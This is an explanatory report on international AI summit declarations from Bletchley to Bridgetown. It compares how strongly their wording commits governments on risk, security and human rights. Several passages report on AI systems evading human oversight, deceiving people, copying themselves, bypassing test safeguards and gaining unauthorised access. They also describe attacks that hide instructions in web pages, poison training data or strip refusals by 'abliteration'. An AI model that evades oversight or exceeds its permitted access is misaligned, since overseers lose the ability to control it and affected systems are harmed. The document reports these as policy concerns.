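# Human rights, security and risk in international AI summit declarations, and what came of them

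## What is an AI summit declaration, and what does endorsing one commit a state to?

An AI summit declaration is a joint text that governments endorse at an international meeting on artificial intelligence. A government that endorses a declaration puts its name to the text but takes on no legal duty. Governments have issued these declarations since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The declarations cover the risks of these models, security, human rights and, increasingly, poorer countries' access to the technology. Critics object that the texts include no body, deadline or review to turn promises into action, don't require anyone to study whose rights an AI system may affect, and give people who are harmed no way to complain.

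### The summits and their endorsers

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, counted 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, according to a note at the foot of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

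South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a short Seoul Declaration, with an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed a longer Ministerial Statement. All three documents are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China is not listed as endorsing either the Declaration or the Ministerial Statement.

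France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) ends with 73 numbered names. The first 58 entries cover 57 countries, because Estonia is listed twice. The rest are bodies such as the UN and the OECD, followed by campaign groups, research institutes and one AI company, Hugging Face. ThePrint reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

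India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration is dated 19 February but came out late on Saturday the 21st, with both the US and China among its endorsers (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The first count of endorsers was 86 countries and two international organisations.

These four meetings form the original series. The Bletchley endorsers looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders looked forward to a "third gathering" in France. Two meetings in November 2026 addressed the same subject but were not part of the series.

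On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company chiefs and researchers, in Paris and by video. Companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside heads of state and government. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries among the first signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

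Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 representatives took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). This meeting differed from the others because its organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), published three days before the summit. The summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua attributes the Call to the summit as a whole and gives no count of endorsing states.

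### Why the counts differ

States and organisations can endorse a declaration after the summit ends, so the count can rise. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published a list of 92 endorsers: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Four more states had evidently joined between the two counts.

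The Paris Call's list of endorsers changed faster. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies, with a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because Sakana AI was no longer listed. By 20 November the total had reached 17 states and 10 developers. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Macron, in a video message to Bridgetown, put the total at 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders.

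A count of endorsers means little without a date and a rule about whom it includes, as the Paris statement of 2025 shows. ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the European and African Unions, which matches the numbered list if Estonia counts twice. Climate Action reported 61 countries and the same two unions, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories in all. None of these totals includes all 73 names on the first list, where the 27 EU member states appear individually and again in the entry for the European Commission.

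### How governments write a declaration

Most of the work on a summit declaration is done before the leaders arrive. The host government writes a draft, delegations propose changes, and leaders or ministers endorse the resulting text. Little of this happens in public, but papers from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, show some of the last stage.

On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent its working party on telecommunications a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft is almost identical to the declaration dated 19 February. Later edits changed "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster". The draft still had a blank for the number of countries and listed placeholder endorsers A, B and C. Every substantive sentence was already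 in place, so in practice the decision left to governments in the last nine days was whether to join.

The Paris statement of 2025 changed slightly more. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the secretariat circulated on 7 February, participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they no longer claim to have done this joint work and only take note of efforts and discussions in international forums.

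By then the EU had already voted to endorse the statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that voting opened on 5 February and closed on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions. All delegations agreed that the Commission should endorse the statement for the Union. Italy added one sentence reserving the right to decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform that the statement announces, because there were too few details about it. Nobody seems to have thought this a problem. A state could agree to the whole text without committing to join the platform, the most concrete item in it.

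The wording of the Paris Call apparently changed even on the day it was signed. In the Canadian version, the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to the list, which matters in any agreement about dangerous technology.

### Declarations, treaties and soft law

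A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules, chiefly that parties must perform a treaty in good faith. States negotiate and sign the text, and for most large treaties they then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. By ratifying, a state accepts being legally bound. If it later breaks the treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and some treaties give a court or committee the power to rule on the matter.

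News reports often speak of countries "signing" a declaration, and the Dutch government uses the same word for the Paris Call, but no further step follows, as it would with a treaty. Calling a document a declaration does not settle whether it is binding, since states have occasionally bound themselves in documents with that title. Lawyers look in the wording for an intention to be bound. The New Delhi declaration leaves little doubt that it is not binding, since it uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

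In practice, governments can endorse one declaration and refuse the next. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, refused the Paris statement, then endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris Call. Britain refused the Paris statement in February 2025 and later endorsed both the New Delhi text and the Paris Call. If these had been treaties, staying out of a later one would not have released either country from an earlier one. Still, the refusals suggest that endorsing a declaration has some political consequences, since a government that thought the text meant nothing would have had little reason to refuse it when some 57 others had endorsed it.

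International lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning agreed standards that have no legal force but may still shape conduct or later law. This can happen when a later text cites an earlier one, as when the Paris Call's signatories name the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul as groundwork for their own. It can also happen when a government attaches legal consequences to a voluntary text. Macron proposed something like this at Bridgetown, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets. The UN's proposal at the same summit, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, would also start as soft law. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said of it, but countries could use it to build national arrangements.

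### From "take note of" to "shall"

All the declarations have the same legal status, but they can commit a government to a good deal or almost nothing, depending mostly on the verb. The table lists the phrases from weakest to strongest. The last row comes from a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024.

| Phrase | Text | Published by | What the government has stated |
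|---|---|---|---|
| "take note of the Global AI Impact Commons" | New Delhi Declaration | India's Ministry of External Affairs | That the thing exists; in UN usage, neither approval nor disapproval |
| "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" | New Delhi Declaration | India's Ministry of External Affairs | That a concern is real |
| "affirm the need for the safe development of AI" | Bletchley Declaration | UK government | A shared position |
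| "encourage all relevant actors" | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Australian Government | A wish about what others do |
| "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Australian Government | Its present intention |
| "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | Bletchley Declaration | UK government | A decision about its own conduct |
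| "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" | Paris Call | Government of the Netherlands | A promise that outsiders can check |
| "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" | Framework Convention | Council of Europe | A legal duty, once it has ratified |

In treaties, "shall" marks a duty, so drafters avoid it in non-binding texts. The word does not appear in the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi texts, or in the Paris Call.

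The strength of a commitment depends on the verb's object and qualifiers as well as the verb itself. The New Delhi endorsers are "committed" only to "advancing our shared aspirations". At Bletchley, governments resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to judge when action is appropriate. The Paris Call sounds close to law when its signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so this commitment requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither.

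A declaration can also use different verbs for different parties. In the Paris Call, developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities and known risks, while policy makers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Policy makers do make a definite commitment elsewhere in the text, to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris Call uses the firmest verbs of the group and is backed by 18 leaders, by Macron's count, while the New Delhi declaration uses some of the weakest and is backed by 90 states. The comparison is rough, since the Paris Call came from a meeting of about 50 people and the New Delhi declaration from a five-day event with tens of thousands of visitors. But it fits the usual pattern of joint drafting, in which each additional government can ask for milder wording.

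### The duties that exist already

A state that endorses a declaration keeps its duties under the treaties it has already ratified. The Seoul ministers acknowledged this when they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, including human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Human rights lawyers divide a state's human rights obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

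A state respects a right by not violating it, so its police must not use face recognition in a way that breaches privacy or discriminates. It protects a right by stopping others from violating it, for instance by regulating employers who let software reject job applicants. It fulfils a right by taking steps so that people can enjoy it in practice, such as making sure that a person who cannot use a digital welfare service still gets the benefit.

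Human rights treaties bind states and, as a rule, do not bind companies directly. This matters for AI, since companies build most of the systems in question. The standard that fills part of the gap is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are soft law too, and they rest on three pillars:

- **The state's duty to protect.** Governments should prevent, investigate and punish abuses by companies, through legislation, regulation and the courts.
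- **The company's responsibility to respect.** A company should avoid harming people's rights and deal with the harm it is involved in, whether or not local law makes it do so. It is expected to practise due diligence, which means finding out how its products and business relationships affect people, acting on the findings and reporting on them. A human rights impact assessment, a structured study of whose rights a system may affect, how severely, and what the company will do about it, is one way to begin.
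- **Access to remedy.** A person whose rights a company has harmed should be able to complain, obtain a decision and have the harm put right. States should provide courts and other complaint bodies for this, and companies should run or join complaint procedures of their own.

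## What do the declarations say about risk and security?

At Bletchley in 2023, governments warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 did not use the word "risk". The word appeared again that autumn in texts that far fewer governments endorsed.

### Frontier risk at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration covers all kinds of AI. Such systems were already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and the endorsing governments affirmed the urgency of dealing with bias, poor transparency and threats to privacy. They also noted the danger of deceptive content. But they went into most detail on frontier models, warning that people might deliberately misuse a model, or that a model might act against the intentions of the people who built or used it, which they called "unintended issues of control". They were most concerned about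 cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation that frontier models could amplify.

In the declaration's best-known sentence, the endorsers wrote that the most significant capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. They did not estimate how likely this was. They said part of the problem was that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict.

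The endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration saw significant risks from AI in daily life, although the summit emphasised other risks. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, described only that emphasis when it later explained that the concern at Bletchley was not the AI that recommends a route or unlocks a phone by recognising a face.

Much of the work fell to companies. In the text that the UK government published, governments only "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluation and other measures. Governments also "encourage" companies to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could meet that request by publishing a plan, without releasing any test results.

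Governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify the risks they had in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own policies according to the level of risk, and the endorsers accepted that these policies might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The wording was firm, but it committed them only to supporting research.

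Six months later in Seoul, the leaders' declaration was more general. The leaders referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" without singling any out. They also described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, whereas safety had been the subject of the whole Bletchley meeting.

The next day, ministers endorsed the Ministerial Statement, which describes the dangers more exactly than any other text from the four summits. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They recognised the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

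The sentence covers only non-state actors, so it applies to a terrorist group that uses a model to make a nerve agent but not to a government that does the same. Ministers addressed states separately, by stressing that AI should be consistent with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which already bind the countries that have ratified them.

The new idea in Seoul was the threshold, the point at which the risks from a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Ministers acknowledged that they had a role in identifying these thresholds. Governments and companies might, for example, agree on a dangerous capability, such as guiding an untrained person through the production of a chemical weapon. Testers would then measure whether a model has it. If it does, the developer would have to show that its safeguards bring the risk back down, for example by making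 the model refuse such requests even when users try to trick it.

Crossing such a threshold would not by itself mean a ban, because the definition depends on safeguards as well as capability. This makes it more useful than a simple limit on what models may do, since the same capability can be valuable to a vaccine researcher and dangerous in other hands. It also makes the threshold harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and ministers did not say who. They listed some things an assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities and limitations, foreseeable misuse, and the wider system in which a company deploys it.

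Ministers only "acknowledged" that they had a role, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, in identifying thresholds. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France, but did not promise to adopt any.

### Why did the United States and Britain refuse the Paris statement?

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains little about those thresholds. The only risk its endorsers named outright was the risk to "information integrity", which covers disinformation and other false or manipulated content. Their promise to "keep" addressing that risk was firm enough, but it was a promise to continue existing work.

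The statement still addressed safety, although critics complained at the time that it had disappeared. The endorsers wanted AI to be safe and secure, wrote that its benefits depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation. But they treated AI safety largely as the work of those earlier meetings. They added nothing on weapons, deliberate misuse or loss of control, and gave most of their attention to access, jobs, energy and the public interest.

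*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, takes a harsher view. It argues that the summit turned to "boosterism" when it should have addressed the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It says the meeting was supposed to continue building agreement on frontier risks but instead revealed deep divisions. However, the change of subject was partly deliberate, since France had called its meeting an "Action" summit and planned a wider agenda than Britain's.

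The United States and Britain both refused to endorse the statement, and the reasons they gave point in nearly opposite directions.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech to the summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", the title of the conference a couple of years before. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". On security, he said the United States would protect its AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, and would try to stop its adversaries from gaining dangerous capabilities. In effect, he was arguing that governments should worry less about the conduct of American developers and more about rival states.

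The British government had a different complaint. A spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but felt it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Taken at face value, this means Britain wanted a more demanding statement.

Neither explanation is fully convincing. The Paris statement proposed no regulation, so Vance's warning applied better to European law, which his speech also attacked, than to the statement itself. The endorsers did reaffirm their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance, which may have been a larger obstacle for the United States. A year later in New Delhi, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The New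 Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, does not mention the United Nations.

Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, saying it offered too little on national security and global governance, but endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less on both. Either the government had changed its standard in the meantime, or these concerns had never been its only reason for declining.

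### What New Delhi left out

The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm", "misuse", "threat" or "frontier". Only one of its seven themes, "Secure and Trusted AI", deals with what might go wrong with the technology itself, and it takes up two short paragraphs.

One phrase in the New Delhi declaration is close to a sentence from Bletchley, but its wording is milder. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important". The Bletchley endorsers also wanted to understand what actions would address the risks, but the New Delhi text has no equivalent.

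The 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", and technical solutions together with policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They did not ask any company to test a model or any government to check one, and they left industry to decide which voluntary measures to take.

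The practical item is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and good practices, with a guidance note. It could be useful, particularly to a small country whose regulator cannot afford to write its own tests. But the endorsers only "recognize the development" of the Commons, and they describe it as voluntary and non-binding. They did not promise to use it, pay for it or add anything to it.

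Khaleej Times reported that the declaration "struck a cautious tone" on dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of them. Delegates may well have discussed them all during the five days. The closest the text comes to acknowledging a harm is its mention of AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called the outcome "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak thought the American endorsement showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential". Russell considered it most important that there were any commitments at all, and thought countries should now turn them into binding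 law.

The New Delhi text contains very little about risk that could help fulfil Russell's hope. A legislator who wanted to turn the text into a rule about dangerous models would first have to decide which dangers to cover. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, though two years older, would be a much better starting point.

The silence probably reflects how India assembled the declaration more than what its endorsers believed. India delayed the release by a day to gather more names, and got the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine to endorse the same text. Many of the endorsing governments were still worried. Seven months later, leaders or ministers of 20 countries launched an appeal for control of frontier models, and 16 of those countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

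### Two meanings of security

The New Delhi declaration kept the word "security" but not "safety", so it matters what governments meant by "security". In AI policy, the word can mean protecting AI systems from attack or protecting states and the public from threats that AI makes worse.

An attacker might steal an AI model, slip corrupted examples into its training data, or hide instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read and obey. The remedies are mostly those of ordinary cybersecurity, such as access controls, monitoring and repair. The New Delhi endorsers evidently meant this kind of protection when they recognised the importance of "security in AI systems". Companies have a commercial reason to provide it, because customers won't buy a product that strangers can take over.

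Protecting the public from AI is a different task, because a system can cause harm while working exactly as its user wants, for example by helping the user break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen. Britain meant this kind of security when it complained that the Paris statement neglected national security. The choice between "safety" and "security" can affect which harms a public body studies. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

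The two kinds of security overlap. If thieves steal a model that can find weaknesses in banking software, the failure to protect the model endangers the public. But a government can do a lot for one kind while neglecting the other, because a model that is almost impossible to steal can still help any paying customer plan an attack. The New Delhi endorsers could therefore praise security without taking a position on the dangers that had worried ministers in Seoul.

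### The Call for Control

Risk returned to intergovernmental texts on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The appeal did not come from a summit, but it has the same legal status as the summit declarations, and governments joined it in the same way.

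The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, whereas the Bletchley endorsers had described possibilities. Such an incident is a safety failure for the developer, who has lost control of a model, and a security breach for the owner of the system the model entered. The signatories accordingly wrote of risks to "safety and security" together.

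They made separate requests of companies, governments and the members of the United Nations.

Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product may miss a dangerous ability that shows up once the safeguards are off, or that a tester can find only by examining how the model works inside.

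Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The signatories said UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This builds on the idea of thresholds from Seoul by adding what would happen when a model crosses one. However, the signatories did not propose any thresholds or say who would measure them.

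Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and a possible new international body. Both are in the text, but in a weaker form. The word "mandatory" describes protocols that companies are to develop for themselves, and a company can usually change its own rules. The signatories did not ask governments to require testing by law. The new body is something for UN members to explore.

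The appeal could still matter politically. The people making it run governments, most of which can legislate, and publicly demanding mandatory testing makes it harder for them to oppose a law later. But the text alone does not commit any of them to a bill.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries took part in the launch. The list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. Three countries took part through their foreign ministers. According to Stanciuc, the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier models, had not signed by the following day, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India. Global Issues reported that the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission by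 20 November.

### The governments' part of the Paris Call

France, Japan and Britain did endorse the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security seven weeks later. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had been among the first to join the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris signatories named the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for their own appeal.

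They also brought back the dangers that the New Delhi endorsers had left out. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories want to reduce dangerous misuse, including in the "cyber and CBRN domains". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Ministers in Seoul had named chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological or nuclear ones. The signatories also cite risks from growing autonomy and from misalignment, including loss of control. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims other than those its developers intended.

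Governments' main promise, made jointly with researchers and developers, was to establish "a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. At present, two institutes can test the same model in different ways and get results that can't be compared. Common technical standards and methods would let a government rely on tests run in another country. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

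The commitments get weaker as they become more specific. The signatories commit to a framework, but say only that common standards "would" support it, existing networks "can" help, and the repository "could" hold test protocols and results. They set no dates and assign nobody to write the framework.

The same thing happens with early warning. The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and call rapid alert systems "essential", but in the next paragraph they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The drafters appear to have settled a disagreement by including both positions.

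Even so, the passage describes a system in which governments and companies would agree on how to classify incidents, then share timely information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents". They would also share warning signs that come before serious harm. These matter because an agent that escapes a test environment without doing damage may reveal a fault that would be disastrous in a more capable model. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

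In the text, developers promised to install ways of shutting down the models they control, but governments did not promise to require or inspect these mechanisms. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained refusals by altering the model itself. Anyone who can download a model can try this, and no developer can shut down a copy on somebody else's computer.

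The Paris Call covers similar dangers to the Bletchley Declaration, but in much more practical terms. It differs most in the evidence it expects to be shared. The Bletchley endorsers encouraged companies to be open about their plans, while the Paris signatories agreed to publish findings, except for sensitive results. That exception is reasonable when a test shows how to make a weapon, but the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive.

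### What governments asked for in Bridgetown

Xinhua reported only that the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity appealed for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity.

Such investment does relate to risk. Before the summit, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill pointed out that many countries can neither test a model from abroad nor prepare for a cyber incident. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. A model built in California can cause damage anywhere, and the places least able to respond may not learn of a fault until it affects them.

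allAfrica (2026) reported that a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, released the day before the summit, recommends that countries test systems in their own languages. Models perform far worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language the developer hardly tested. On this view, capacity-building is a safety measure, and governments in Paris and New Delhi were wrong to treat access and danger as competing subjects.

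The two hosts went further than this in their own remarks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk. He may have been referring to the Call to Action or only making a personal appeal, and Xinhua's account of the document includes no such request. He also said that AI models could not be allowed to develop faster than people's ability to control their safety.

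Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would give control to the country using a model, whereas in the Paris Call developers promise to shut down their own models. Her proposals were the boldest from the meeting, but they were one leader's opinions, not commitments by the states that attended.

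Mottley also reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne similarly said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Ranne's government helped to launch that appeal, so it had an interest in the appeal's success.

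### Military AI

Global Issues reported that discussions in Bridgetown did not cover military uses of AI. But Guterres raised them with Mottley, warning that the ability to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and repeating a call to ban autonomous weapons. The 2025 Paris statement had touched on the subject only by listing humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among questions for "global reflection".

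Governments discuss military uses of AI separately, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which have met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. This separation has a drawback, because the same frontier model can write software for a bank and help an army choose targets. A government can endorse every civilian declaration without saying anything about how its own forces use AI, although many people consider that the most obvious security question.

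### The texts compared

The table covers the wording on risk and security only. For the Bridgetown Call it relies on Xinhua's report.

| Text | Risks named | Who should act | Firmest wording on risk or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias and threats to privacy | Frontier developers and governments | Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "as appropriate act" |
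| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "The broad range of risks from AI", with none singled out | Frontier developers and governments | Leaders "recognise" developers' particular responsibility |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons for non-state actors; models that evade human oversight | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Ministers "acknowledge" a role in identifying thresholds |
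| Paris statement, February 2025 | Risks to information integrity | All endorsers | Endorsers "will keep addressing" these risks |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | Industry, through voluntary measures; governments, through "appropriate policy frameworks" | Endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Systems that get round test safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and enter other systems without permission | Companies, governments and UN member states | Leaders "call for" testing, shared incident reports and a possible institution |
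| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber and CBRN misuse; growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control; removal of safeguards | Governments, researchers and developers | Signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | None in Xinhua's report | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | The Call urges more investment in AI capacity |

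## What do the declarations say about human rights?

Human rights and risk disappeared from the declarations at about the same time, and only risk returned. In the autumn of 2026, the governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call wrote at some length about dangerous models, but neither group used the words "human rights".

A government can mention human rights in a declaration without committing itself to much, by naming them as a value AI ought to serve or by listing harm to them among the risks that someone has to manage. It may also acknowledge that it already has legal duties on human rights, which apply to AI as they do to everything else. Only this acknowledgement lets a reader conclude that some uses of AI are already unlawful.

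| Text | Wording | How rights appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms"; "to realise the enjoyment of human rights"; their protection "needs to be addressed" | A value, a possible benefit of AI, and an issue to manage |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | A value |
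| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | The importance of acting consistently with international law, including human rights law | An existing legal duty |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Human rights law and humanitarian law, among questions for "global reflection" | A value, and a legal duty treated as a topic for discussion |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | Absent |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "must be developed and used in line with international law" | A legal duty, by implication only |
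| Paris Call, November 2026 | "to protect the interests of those affected" | Absent; "interests" instead |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The phrase "human rights" occurs three times in the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration. The endorsers welcomed earlier international efforts to protect human rights, and hoped that AI in services such as health and education would help people enjoy them. They also welcomed "the recognition" that ten matters needed attention, including the protection of human rights, transparency, fairness, regulation, ethics and privacy.

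The list combines design choices, such as how explainable to make a system, with legal duties, such as protecting the rights in a human rights treaty that a state has ratified. The endorsers called all ten matters "critically important" but did not mention that governments already had legal obligations on some of them. They referred to "applicable legal frameworks" twice, both times to allow for differences between countries.

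In the week of the summit, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International criticised the declaration in the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They welcomed its references to the protection and enjoyment of rights but feared these were "mere lip service", because the text did not mention governments' obligations under existing human rights law. The text does indeed omit these obligations. They also complained that the summit had given attention to alarm about the future at the expense of real harm, such as welfare software that threatens the right to social security. That criticism fits the meeting better than the declaration, which also covered everyday uses of AI.

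Amnesty added that no human rights groups were present. Some civil society organisations attended, however, and several asked governments to regulate harms that were already well established. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists their examples, including software that influences workers' pay and automated decisions about who receives social benefits.

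Six months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Seoul summit that AI governance should put human rights, dignity and agency "front and center", as China Daily reported. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders mentioned human rights in one of nine paragraphs, which made protecting them one purpose of international cooperation, along with protecting democratic values and the rule of law. This wording supports human rights more strongly than anything in the Bletchley text, but it only states an aim.

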